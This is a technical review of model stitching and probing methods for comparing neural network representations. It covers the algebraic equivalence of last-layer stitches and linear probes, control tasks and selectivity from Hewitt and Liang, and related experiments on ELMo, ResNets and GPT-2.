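# Stitching layers as probes: control tasks, selectivity, and whether stitching measures encoding or recoverability

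## What stitching layers and probes are, and what each was meant to show

Model stitching compares two trained neural networks. An experimenter cuts both networks at some depth, joins the lower part of one to the upper part of the other through a small new layer, trains only that layer, and measures how well the hybrid performs the original task. If the hybrid does about as well as an intact network, researchers usually conclude that the two networks represent their inputs in similar ways. Probing studies one network at a time. The experimenter trains a small classifier on the network's internal values and treats its accuracy as a sign of what those values contain. Both methods attach a small supervised model to a network whose weights are fixed. Since 2019 researchers have raised doubts about what a probe's accuracy shows, and many of these doubts also apply to stitching.

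### Layers, activations and representations

The neural networks discussed here are chains of functions. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, write such a network as f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1, where each f_l is one layer. A layer turns one list of numbers into another, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how. The numbers a layer puts out for a given input are its activations. Together, as one vector, they are the network's representation of that input at that layer.

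In an image classifier, the first layer takes pixels as input and the last outputs a score for each class. Training doesn't specify what any particular number in the layers between should represent, but their activations do have a shape. A convolutional network keeps a grid of positions that follows the layout of the image, with one number per channel at each position. A transformer splits the input into tokens (patches, in the case of an image) and keeps one vector for each.

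This is why comparing the insides of two networks is harder than comparing their outputs. A high score for "cat" means the same in both networks. But suppose a layer in one network outputs the pair (stripes, roundness), and the matching layer in the other outputs (roundness, stripes). The pairs differ in each entry, but swapping the entries of one makes them identical. Anyone comparing the layers therefore has to decide which differences to ignore. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists the usual options, which range from reorderings and rotations to affine maps, which multiply the vector by an invertible matrix and add a constant. They also report the objection that ignoring all invertible linear differences ignores too much, because when a layer has more units than there are inputs in the comparison, all full-rank representations count as equivalent, whatever the networks have learned.

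### Probes

The linear probe comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They took a network, recorded its activations h at some layer, and fitted the simplest useful classifier to them:

prediction = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a matrix and b a vector, both learned from labelled examples, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training minimises cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probability given to the correct label falls. No training signal passes back into the network, so Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Fitting the classifier is a convex problem, so the result does not depend on the starting point. Later work, like the rest of this report, uses "probe" more broadly for any supervised model trained on a frozen representation to predict a chosen property.

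Alain and Bengio's best-known measurement concerns ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A probe on the raw input had an error of 0.99. The error was 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last, and it fell at almost every block in between. The probes do far better on the deeper layers even though those layers hold no more information about the image than the pixels do. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so it cannot add information about the image, by a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality.

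Alain and Bengio answered that a probe measures how easily a linear classifier can pick out the class, not the quantity of information. That ease rises with depth in ResNet-50. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump that contains more information. Only the photograph could save someone's life, because it is in a form that a person can use in time. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they describe probing as a way to ask whether any information about a given factor is present in a part of the model. By their own argument, a linear probe's failure can't show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form the probe can't read.

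In Alain and Bengio's small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across untrained layers, so a good probe score need not reflect anything the network learned. They also warned that a probe with too many input features could overfit. They cited the finding that very large models can fit random labels on ImageNet, and said that probe measurements in that situation would be meaningless.

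The method worked well enough as a diagnostic. They built a deliberately bad 128-layer network with a shortcut around the first half, and the probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal even as the whole network trained.

### Stitched networks

Stitching is slightly older. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) asked whether two networks with entirely different weights "capture the same visual information". They called two representations φ and φ′ equivalent if there is a map E such that φ′(x) ≈ Eφ(x) for every image x. They pointed out that the existence of such a map is not very interesting by itself, because if φ is invertible, one can always recover the image from φ(x) and compute φ′ from it. They therefore tested whether a simple map was enough, using a bank of linear filters.

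There is more than one way to find E. Lenc and Vedaldi passed E's output through the upper layers of the second network and adjusted E until the final classification was correct, which requires labelled images. They called E a stitching layer and the combined networks "Franken-CNNs".

The *sender* is the trained, frozen network whose lower layers supply the representation r(x). The *receiver* is the trained, frozen network whose upper layers, g, produce the output. The *stitching layer*, or *stitch*, is the small trained map s between them, and the *stitched network* is g(s(r(x))).

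Lenc and Vedaldi's receiver was AlexNet, an early deep image classifier with five convolutional layers. One sender was trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs), and one on a mixture of both. They trained every stitch on ImageNet. The intact receiver's first guess was wrong for 43% of images (its top-1 error). The stitched networks had the following top-1 errors.

| Join after layer | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Mixed sender |
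|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

When the sender's activations went straight into the receiver with no stitch, the error was above 99%. The stitch therefore greatly reduced the error, and Lenc and Vedaldi interpreted it as translating between two codes for much the same content. They concluded that the first two layers are generic and interchangeable, while the fifth is more specific to the task. They noted that even the 65% is far better than chance. That comparison is generous, because the stitch was trained on ImageNet labels, and a layer trained that way would score above chance even on a poor representation.

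### The 2021 experiments

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) brought the method wider attention. It describes two extreme pictures of what training does. In the "snowflakes" picture, every successful network works in its own way, and its parts are useless in any other. In the "Anna Karenina" picture, named for Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, successful networks all arrive at roughly the same internal representations. If the Anna Karenina picture is right, the lower layers of one good network should work when plugged into another.

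Sender and receiver stay frozen throughout. For convolutional networks, the stitch is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map to the channels at every position in the image. It can mix channels but cannot move information between positions. Batch normalisation layers before and after the stitch rescale each channel to a standard range. According to Bansal and colleagues, these layers help training without widening the range of functions the stitch can represent. For transformers, the stitch is a linear map applied to each token separately, which in their case is a 768×768 matrix with about 590,000 weights. They chose these forms so that the stitched network has the same architecture as the receiver and differs from the two original networks in only one layer.

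They score the result with the *stitching penalty*. Let L be the loss or the error on the task, and S the set of stitches allowed:

stitching penalty = min over s in S of L(g ∘ s ∘ r) − L(intact receiver)

A lower penalty is better. A penalty of zero means that the sender's lower layers work as well in the receiver as its own did, and a negative penalty means that they work better. The paper says that a representation is at least as good as the receiver's own when the penalty is "non-negative", but this must be a sign error, since a large positive penalty would then count as success. The wording may come from the same passage's use of test accuracy as an example of a loss, because the sign would be reversed for accuracy. Bansal and colleagues' appendix uses the same sign convention as this report.

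In practice, training may not reach the minimum in the formula. Bansal and colleagues train the stitch by gradient descent on the training set and compute the penalty on the test set, but gradient descent through a frozen nonlinear receiver is not guaranteed to find the best stitch. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined two large vision models, DINOv2 as sender and SigLIP2 as receiver, after the second of 24 layers, using a small two-layer network as the stitch. The stitch reached 25.1% accuracy when trained on labels from a random start, and 51.7% when first trained to reproduce the receiver's final features and then trained on the labels. A high penalty can therefore result from a failure to find a good stitch, which is not a concern with a linear probe's score.

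Bansal and colleagues' main experiment varied only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and stitched each pair at successive depths. The six architectures they tested included a vision transformer and residual networks of several widths and depths. The stitched networks' error stayed close to the originals' at every depth, with a gap of up to 3% according to their summary. Stitching networks trained on separate halves of the data gave similar results. They conjecture that nearly all solutions reached by ordinary training can be stitched together in this way, and call this property stitching connectivity.

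A second experiment removed the labels from the sender's training. Self-supervised methods such as SimCLR, SwAV and DINO learn a representation from images alone, and only a final linear classifier is trained with labels. Bansal and colleagues stitched ImageNet networks trained this way into a receiver trained with labels, and found a gap of up to 5%. They also tested senders trained with weaker labels, either only to tell animals from objects or with half the labels randomised. The lower layers of these senders still worked about as well as the receiver's own through the first half of the network. This no longer held when all the labels were randomised.

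The penalty also fell below zero when they stitched a sender trained on 25,000 images into a receiver trained on 10,000, meaning that the stitched network beat the intact receiver. No symmetric measure of similarity could capture this, and it is probably the paper's best argument for treating stitching as a separate tool.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, reached the seed result independently at about the same time, also with a single affine stitch. They mostly trained the stitch to imitate the receiver's outputs instead of the true labels, and report that this choice made no difference to their main observations. Their worst case, a join after the first convolutional layer of a small residual network, kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy, which is more than a "little loss", but most of their joins on that network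 kept nearly all of it.

Bansal and colleagues concluded from results like these that networks trained in very different ways have nearly equivalent representations, though the results are also consistent with another interpretation. For one pair of networks on CIFAR-10, one SimCLR and one supervised, they also computed centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how far two sets of activations share the same geometry. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across the layers, while the stitching penalty never passed 3%. They inferred that the two networks differ only in directions that are irrelevant to the classification. The representations may equally well differ in ways that matter, considerably in some layers, with the stitch extracting enough information from one network for the other to classify accurately. The penalty cannot distinguish these interpretations, because it measures only how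 accurate the outputs are and does not include the receiver's own activations.

Bansal and colleagues wrote that a powerful enough stitch could learn to turn any representation into any other, so they kept theirs linear. They also tested it on an untrained sender, and they distinguished stitching from linear probes, which they thought poorly suited to early layers. According to Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, several recent papers question whether a stitch trained on labels can be evidence of similarity at all, since networks that rely on different cues in the image may still stitch together well.

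A label-trained stitch learns the same task that the experimenter then uses to evaluate the stitched network, so good performance could reflect the two networks or only what the stitch itself learned.

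## When a stitched network is exactly a linear probe

At the join just below the receiver's final linear classifier, algebra shows that the stitch can learn the task by itself. The stitched network there is a linear probe on the sender.

### The last layer

Suppose that only a linear classifier remains above the join. It takes a vector z of d features and gives each of K classes a score, called a logit:

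g(z) = Uz + b

U is a K×d matrix and b a vector of K offsets, both frozen. An affine stitch multiplies the sender's representation r by a matrix S and adds a vector c, so the stitched network computes

logits = U(Sr + c) + b = (US)r + (Uc + b)

This is a matrix times r plus a constant vector, which is the form of a linear probe. Whether the stitch can reach every linear probe depends on U. A probe with weights W and offsets a requires US = W and Uc + b = a. Both equations have a solution if U has full row rank, meaning that no class's row of weights is a weighted sum of the other rows. In that case the pseudoinverse U⁺ = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹ satisfies UU⁺ = I, and the solution is

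S = U⁺W, c = U⁺(a − b)

Full row rank requires at least as many features as classes. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 easily meets this requirement, with 512 features at this point and ten classes.

The stitched networks and the linear probes are therefore the same set of functions, so they have the same lowest loss. This loss doesn't depend on the receiver, since any U with full row rank, even one filled with random numbers, gives the same value. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) state a version of this result in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*. When the part above the join is linear, the stitching error is equivalent to the model's own risk, which is its expected loss on new data. For nonlinear upper parts, they obtain only bounds.

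The result also covers a stitch into the output of a ResNet's last residual block. The network averages that output over all positions before classifying it. A 1×1 stitch applies the same affine map at every position, so it doesn't matter whether the averaging comes before or after it. The stitch is therefore a linear probe on averaged features. Batch normalisation around the stitch doesn't change this, because it is also affine after training.

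One published control is consistent with the algebra. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained sixteen small ResNets on CIFAR-10, stitched every ordered pair of them at every combination of blocks, and repeated this with untrained networks. Accuracy with an untrained network was mostly low, as they had hoped. But when the sender was trained and the receiver was not, some stitches near the end of both networks reached high accuracy. A random classifier matrix almost always has full row rank, so the stitch can turn it into a good classifier.

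At this join, if the receiver's classifier is already the best linear classifier for its own features, the stitching penalty is the sender's best linear-probe loss minus the receiver's. If the sender's classifier is also the best for its own features, swapping the two networks only reverses the penalty's sign. The asymmetry that Bansal and colleagues list among the advantages of stitching then means only that one network's features are easier to classify here than the other's.

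The equality holds for the best achievable loss, but the result of training can depend on the receiver. A gradient step on S changes the effective weights US by UUᵀ times the step that a probe would take, so learning is slow in directions where U has small singular values. Weight decay on S also penalises effective weights more in those directions. A stitch trained briefly or heavily regularised may therefore score differently with different receivers. The problem is convex, as it is for a linear probe. When the targets are the receiver's outputs, as in the experiments of Csiszárik and colleagues, the stitch is still a linear probe, but it predicts those outputs rather than the labels.

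### Where the equivalence fails

A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its width. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,000, the unembedding matrix U has 50,000 rows but a rank of at most 1,000, and the stitch S can produce only probes of the form W = US. If the sender has the same width, an unrestricted probe has 50 million trainable weights, while the stitch has one million.

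A smaller case shows why the receiver now matters. Suppose there are three classes and one feature, with U = (1, 0, −1) and no offsets. The logits are always (z, 0, −z), so the middle class never has the highest score, whatever the sender provides. With U = (1, −1, 0), the third class never has the highest score. A linear probe on the sender has neither limitation.

Some image classifiers have the same problem. ResNet-18 scores ImageNet's 1,000 classes from only 512 features, so the equivalence fails for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. It does hold for one trained on CIFAR-10.

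A final normalisation also breaks the equivalence. Many transformers apply layer normalisation before the output matrix. This subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on the input, so the logits are no longer a linear function of r. They are also bounded, because the normalised vector has a fixed length before the learned rescaling. A linear probe's scores can be arbitrarily large, so the probe can become as confident as the data allow.

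### The stitched probe family

At earlier joins, g is a stack of frozen nonlinear layers. For a given g and a set 𝒮 of permitted stitches, define the *stitched probe family* as

{ g ∘ s : s ∈ 𝒮 }

Training a stitch on labels means searching this family for the function of r(x) with the lowest loss, and training a probe means doing the same search over a different family.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the connection formal. They use usable information, the drop in the best achievable prediction loss when a restricted family of predictors gets access to a representation. Their family consists of the receiver's upper part g, applied to the receiver's own representation, together with every g ∘ s, applied to the sender's. With the sender's representation alone, the best loss is that of the best stitched network.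 With both representations, a predictor can use whichever gives the lower loss. The difference is

max(0, best stitched loss − loss of the intact receiver)

This is the stitching penalty with negative values set to zero. It measures the usable label information that the receiver's representation adds to the sender's, for predictors in this one family. The penalty is therefore a probing measurement in the strict sense, though setting negative values to zero discards cases where a better sender improves the receiver.

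In a plain feedforward receiver, the stitch merges with the first matrix above it, so the stitched network is a multilayer probe with most of its weights fixed in advance. An ordinary multilayer probe of the same shape trains all its weights. The family of such probes therefore contains every stitched network, and its best loss is never higher than the best stitched loss.

Stitched networks and linear probes can each compute functions that the other can't. If the sender supplies one number and the frozen decoder computes its absolute value, the stitched network can separate middle values from both extremes, which no linear classifier on that number can do. But a stitched network whose decoder has bounded outputs can't reproduce a linear probe's scores.

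For accuracy alone, the linear probe comes close to being a special case. Suppose that at some point z₀ the decoder gives every class the same score, and that its matrix of derivatives there, J, has full row rank. Set S = εJ⁺W and c = z₀ + εJ⁺a, with ε very small. To first order,

g(Sr + c) ≈ g(z₀) + ε(Wr + a)

All the scores are nearly equal, so the cross-entropy is poor. But the scores are in the same order as the linear probe's, and accuracy depends only on that order. Such a stitch would be as accurate as the probe while keeping the receiver's input within a tiny region that its own lower layers may never reach. The construction is harder for a convolutional stitch, which must use the same S and c at every position. It also shows only that such stitches can exist, and gradient descent may find something quite different.

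### Counting parameters

ResNet-18 has 64 channels in its early blocks and 512 in its last. An affine stitch between layers of equal width n has n² + n parameters, not counting normalisation layers.

| Trained part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Affine stitch, 64 channels | 64 × 64 + 64 | 4,160 |
| Affine stitch, 512 channels | 512 × 512 + 512 | 262,656 |
| Ten-class linear probe, 512 features | 512 × 10 + 10 | 5,130 |

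By this count, the last-layer stitch has about fifty times as many parameters as the linear probe, but for CIFAR-10 the two represent exactly the same functions. The classifier matrix U has rank 10, so its 512-dimensional input space contains 502 independent directions that have no effect on the logits. These directions account for 502 × 513 = 257,526 of the stitch's 262,656 parameters, which leaves 5,130, the same number as in the probe.

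The early stitch has fewer parameters than the probe in the table, but its output passes through most of the receiver's roughly eleven million frozen weights, so the result can be a highly nonlinear function of the sender's activations. A linear probe at that layer would have 650 parameters if it averaged each channel over the image, and 655,370 if it used every value on a 32×32 grid. These parameter counts don't show which method can fit more labellings of the data. Training on permuted labels, discussed later, tests that more directly.

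### The "happy middle" argument

Bansal and colleagues defend stitching as a "happy middle" between plugging the sender directly into the receiver, which they argue is too strict, and training all the layers above the join, which they argue is too lenient. They also argue that stitching improves on linear probes, which are poorly suited to early layers and don't measure compatibility.

They are right that plugging one network directly into another would fail, even if the two differed only in the order of their units. Csiszárik and colleagues connected networks without a stitch for two CIFAR-10 architectures and measured average cross-entropies of 6.99 and 4.69 against the receiver's outputs. Giving all ten classes equal probability would score 2.30, so the unstitched networks were assigning high probability to the wrong classes.

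To test the lenient extreme, Bansal and colleagues froze the lower layers of an untrained ResNet-164, then reinitialised and trained the layers above. They report that this procedure can fail to distinguish a trained representation from a random one. Their main text describes fine-tuning as starting from the receiver's weights, but reinitialising the upper layers removes those weights, so they tested a very large probe instead. The experiment supports the worry about high-capacity probes, but it doesn't show how fine-tuning from the receiver's weights would behave.

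The objection to linear probes applies only to comparisons between different depths. Alain and Bengio found that probe accuracy rises with depth, so a linear probe on an early layer of a good network will do worse than one on a late layer of a mediocre network. An experimenter can still use linear probes to compare the same layer of two networks. Stitching also has a depth effect. Hernandez and colleagues found low accuracy when they stitched early sender layers into much later receiver layers. At the receiver's last block, accuracy has to be low because the stitch is then a linear probe on an early layer.

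Stitching has an advantage over linear probes at matching early layers, because it can detect information that later layers will use but that no linear classifier can use yet. The drawback of this sensitivity shows in Bansal and colleagues' test with an untrained sender, where the penalty was low in the early layers and high only further up. They take this to mean that early trained layers resemble random ones, and note that centred kernel alignment gives the same result. An equally good explanation is that an early random layer preserves most of the image, and the stitch and the receiver can recover the relevant information from it. Under either explanation, stitching has trouble distinguishing a trained sender from an untrained one in the early layers, which is also where linear probes are weakest.

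Training doesn't always find the powerful decoder either. Mai and colleagues trained a stitch on labels after layer 2 and got 25.1%, far below linear probes of the two complete models, DINOv2 (46.7%) and SigLIP2 (53.5%). This is probably because gradients have to pass through 22 frozen layers to reach the stitch.

Bansal and colleagues also say that the stitch only aligns representations and that "stitching is not learning". This is wrong at the last layer, where fitting the stitch is algebraically the same as fitting a classifier. Stitching a network to itself gives further evidence against the claim, because there is nothing to align. When Mai and colleagues inserted their two-layer stitch after layer 22 of DINOv2, with DINOv2 as both sender and receiver, accuracy on a satellite-image dataset was 69.9%, compared with 46.7% for the linear probe. Stitches between DINOv2 and SigLIP2 at the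 same layer reached 71.8% and 72.2%, so most of the improvement over the probe did not require a second network. These models had never been trained on the satellite task, so the stitch had more to learn than in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where both networks had already learned the task.

That leaves compatibility. Bansal and colleagues write that linear probes lack this "operational interpretation", by which they mean that a penalty of 3% implies that replacing the receiver's first layers with the sender's lowers accuracy by at most 3%. This holds for any stitched network with that score. But at the last layer, the linear probe supports the same statement, because one can rewrite the probe as a stitch into any receiver that meets the rank condition. Since the statement holds for every such receiver, it gives no information about this one in particular.

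At earlier joins the receiver constrains the result, but a high score still doesn't mean that the receiver gets the kind of input it was trained on. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiment, each sender layer stitched well into all receiver layers at the same relative depth or earlier, even distant ones. One layer can't do the same job as nearly every layer before it, so a good stitch doesn't show that two layers do the same job. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the networks may keep much more detail about the image than people usually assume, or that the stitch may construct unusual inputs that happen to produce the right class.

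Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, looked for such inputs. For each receiver layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from abnormal ones and applied it to the output of label-trained stitches. In most cases the detector completely separated the stitched activations from the normal ones, while accuracy stayed high. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the stitch started as the identity map and training did not need to change it. When they stitched each layer to every layer of its own network, the layer itself gave the highest accuracy in 63.75% of cases for ResNet-18 and 24.17% for a small vision transformer. Athanasiadis and colleagues also warn that training on labels can be "overly forgiving", because the stitch can exploit irregularities in how the networks reach their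 decisions.

So compatibility in this setting means some affine map of the sender's activations makes the receiver output the right labels. This is more than a linear probe shows at an early layer, but it is far from showing that the two representations are interchangeable. Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failed stitch as evidence that two layers are functionally different. That inference is reasonable only if training would have found a working stitch if one existed.

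### What a borrowed decoder changes

Stitching is only partly analogous to probing away from the last layer. An ordinary probe learns its whole decoder from the representation, while a stitched probe uses a decoder already fitted to another network's activations and learns only the map into it. The fixed decoder restricts what the stitch can learn, but it also supplies knowledge of the task, so a good score can depend on the sender, the stitch and the receiver together. An experimenter using an ordinary probe can train a new output for, say, an object's colour, whereas a stitch has to use the outputs the receiver already has.

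The scores also have different reference points. Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with chance, a baseline or another layer, whereas a stitching penalty is the drop from the intact receiver's accuracy. Suppose a linear classifier can reach 90% on CIFAR-10 from a sender's final features. If the sender is stitched at the last layer, the stitched network reaches 90% whether the intact receiver's accuracy is 90% or 95%, but the penalty is zero with the first receiver and five points with the second.

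In Mai and colleagues' tests of four vision models, the sender's quality seems to have mattered more than the receiver's. When CLIP, the weakest of the four in their setting, was the sender, the stitched network couldn't match a stronger receiver, but it performed well when CLIP was the receiver and the sender was stronger. A probe would produce the same pattern, since its accuracy depends on the representation it reads.

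Because a stitching score depends on the receiver, Almudévar and Ortega stitch in both directions. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained vision models, dividing each stitched accuracy by the intact receiver's accuracy. The two directions gave similar ratios for many pairs but very different ones for a substantial number, so Almudévar and Ortega use the lower ratio as the similarity score. This is a stricter test than a single stitch at earlier layers, but at the last layer it compares only two linear-probe accuracies. Two networks whose final features are equally easy to classify will therefore score close to 1, no matter how much those features differ in other ways.

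## Control tasks and selectivity in probing research

At the last join, a stitch trained on labels can learn the task by itself, just as a linear probe can. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a well-known check for this problem in probes. Hewitt and Liang point out that when a representation preserves everything in its input, a large enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough examples. If such a probe tags parts of speech well, the network may have organised words by their grammar, or the probe itself may have learned to tag. They propose training the same kind of probe on a second task with arbitrary labels and measuring how much worse it does.

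### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang worked with text, where each word in a sentence has its own vector. They distinguish a word type, such as *bark*, from its tokens, which are its individual occurrences. A control task has the same inputs and the same possible outputs as the real task, and it meets two requirements:

- *Structure*: a token's label depends only on its word type, so every *bark* has the same label.
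- *Randomness*: the experimenter draws the label of each word type independently at random.

Because the labels are random, grammatical information doesn't help predict them. The task is still learnable because each word type has a single label, so a probe that can identify a word from its vector and memorise its label will also be right when that word appears in new sentences. If every token had its own random label, any probe would score at chance on new sentences, whatever its capacity.

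In the control task for part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word type one of 45 tags, with probabilities that match the tags' real frequencies.

Suppose the training text is "the dogs bark" and "the bark", with three word types and three possible tags. A random draw makes *the* a verb, *dogs* a verb and *bark* a determiner.

| Sentence | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
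| the dogs bark | determiner, noun, verb | verb, verb, determiner |
| the bark | determiner, noun | verb, determiner |

*Bark* has a different real tag in each of the two sentences but the same control tag in both. To solve the control task, the probe has to identify which word a vector came from and output the label it has stored for that word.

The probe is then tested on "the cats bark". On the real task, it may tag *cats* correctly because the vector for *cats* resembles the one for *dogs*. On the control task, it can only guess the tag for *cats*, which had no label in training. If the three tags are equally likely, its best expected score is (1 + 1 + 1/3)/3, or about 78%. Hewitt and Liang's general ceiling is likewise the share of test tokens whose types occurred in training, plus the remaining share multiplied by chance accuracy.

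They define the *selectivity* of a probe as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and recommend probes that combine high accuracy with high selectivity.

### The ELMo experiments

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model trained on 5.5 billion words. ELMo has two layers of LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time, and it runs them in both directions. They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, newspaper text labelled by hand for grammar. The part-of-speech probes on ELMo's first layer had the following accuracies, in per cent.

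| Probe | Setting | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | default, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With the default settings, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small tagging gain may come from the probe's greater expressivity. The linear probe can also memorise, since it gave 71.2% of tokens the correct arbitrary tag.

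In the rank-10 setting, the probe compresses each vector to ten numbers before it computes the 45 scores. This lowers accuracy on the real task by at most 0.2 points and on the control task by 7 to 12 points, so the default probes had far more capacity than tagging needs. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some of the probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the usual way to constrain probes at the time. It raised the linear probe's selectivity but slightly lowered that of the probes with hidden layers. Weight decay and smaller training sets worked better for tagging, though only at some settings.

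The extra capacity also changed the kinds of errors the probe made. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often tagged *Systems* as a plural proper noun, although the treebank labels it as singular. The linear probe did this much less often. Hewitt and Liang guess that the larger probe combines two cues, the plural ending and the word's place in a proper name, into a distinction that ELMo itself may not encode.

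They ran a second task, dependency edge prediction, in which the probe picks the word that each word grammatically depends on. In the control version, each word type always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. With default settings, a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, had 89.0% accuracy on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. With dropout, its selectivity was 16.7. The paper's text also gives 16.7 for the default settings, but this seems to be a mistake, because a separate experiment with those settings gives 6.7. The lower figure is probably right, which would make the bilinear probe's advantage over larger probes smaller than the text suggests.

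The default probe with one hidden layer had 92.3% real accuracy on this task and 93.0% control accuracy, a selectivity of −0.7. The control task is easier because it only requires choosing between three fixed targets, while the real task requires finding a word's grammatical parent. A selectivity near zero therefore means something different here than it does for tagging, and it doesn't show that ELMo holds no syntax.

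### Comparing layers

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with a baseline that runs an untrained LSTM over ELMo's trained word embeddings, so only the processing of context is untrained. The linear probe gave the following results, with control accuracies calculated as the difference between the other two columns.

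| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 is 0.6 points better on accuracy, but layer 2 is 5.4 points better on selectivity, entirely because its control accuracy is lower. Hewitt and Liang argue that word identity is a useful cue for tagging and is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input. Layer 1's small lead in accuracy may therefore come from this cue rather than from a better representation of grammar.

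The comparison with the baseline matters more. On part-of-speech accuracy alone, layer 2 barely beats the baseline, an LSTM that learned nothing, but the probe memorises arbitrary labels much less well from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on layer 2 can't rely on word identity in the same way, so they must use something that ELMo learned. This is plausible, but "can't" is too strong, since the probe still reproduces 65% of the arbitrary tags from layer 2.

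They also describe layer 2's higher selectivity as consistent across all their probes, but they report a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2 for the bilinear dependency probe.

### Control representations

The untrained LSTM is a *control representation*. The experimenter keeps the real labels but replaces the trained representation, to measure how well the probe can learn the real task without whatever the network gained in training. A control task instead replaces the labels and keeps the representation, which shows how well the probe can learn an arbitrary rule from it. The untrained senders in the stitching experiments of Bansal and colleagues and of Hernandez and colleagues are also control representations.

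Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, argued for this baseline a year before Hewitt and Liang. They used a classifier with 1,000 hidden units to probe LSTMs trained on several objectives, including language modelling and translation, as well as LSTMs with random weights. The table below gives part-of-speech accuracy for the best LSTM layer of an untrained network and of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The last column is the score from giving each word its most frequent tag.

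| Share of the probe's training data | Untrained | Language model | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

With all the data, the untrained network is about 3 points behind and beats the networks that Zhang and Bowman trained as autoencoders. With 1% of the data, it is 20 points behind and does worse than the most-frequent-tag rule.

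Zhang and Bowman suspected that random weights mix the words of a sentence but preserve their identities, so that a classifier with enough examples can memorise combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained classifiers to name a nearby word from a single LSTM state. The classifiers did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. This shows that information about neighbouring words is available in untrained networks, though not that the tagging classifier used it. It also makes it unlikely that the language model's advantage in tagging comes from neighbouring words being easier to identify.

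The last column of the table helps interpret selectivity. A tagger that uses only the identity of each word can score about 90% on this treebank. Most of a 97% score could therefore come from word identity, and good representations differ in the last few points.

### The prompting objection

Hewitt and Liang say that, by construction, only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) dispute this in *Probing via Prompting*. They put a sequence of trainable vectors in front of a sentence, keep the language model GPT-2 frozen, and take the tag from its next-token prediction, so their probe has no separate classifier. They compare it with two ordinary probes, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

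| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real | Trained GPT-2, control | Random GPT-2, real | Random GPT-2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Always the commonest tag | 12.58 | 6.58 | 12.58 | 6.58 |

The prompting probe has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. It does well on the other control, a random model, where it barely beats always guessing the most common tag. This suggests that it learns very little by itself. Li and colleagues trust the random-model result. They argue that control accuracy would not depend on the representation if it measured the probe alone, but it fell for all three probes when they randomised GPT-2.

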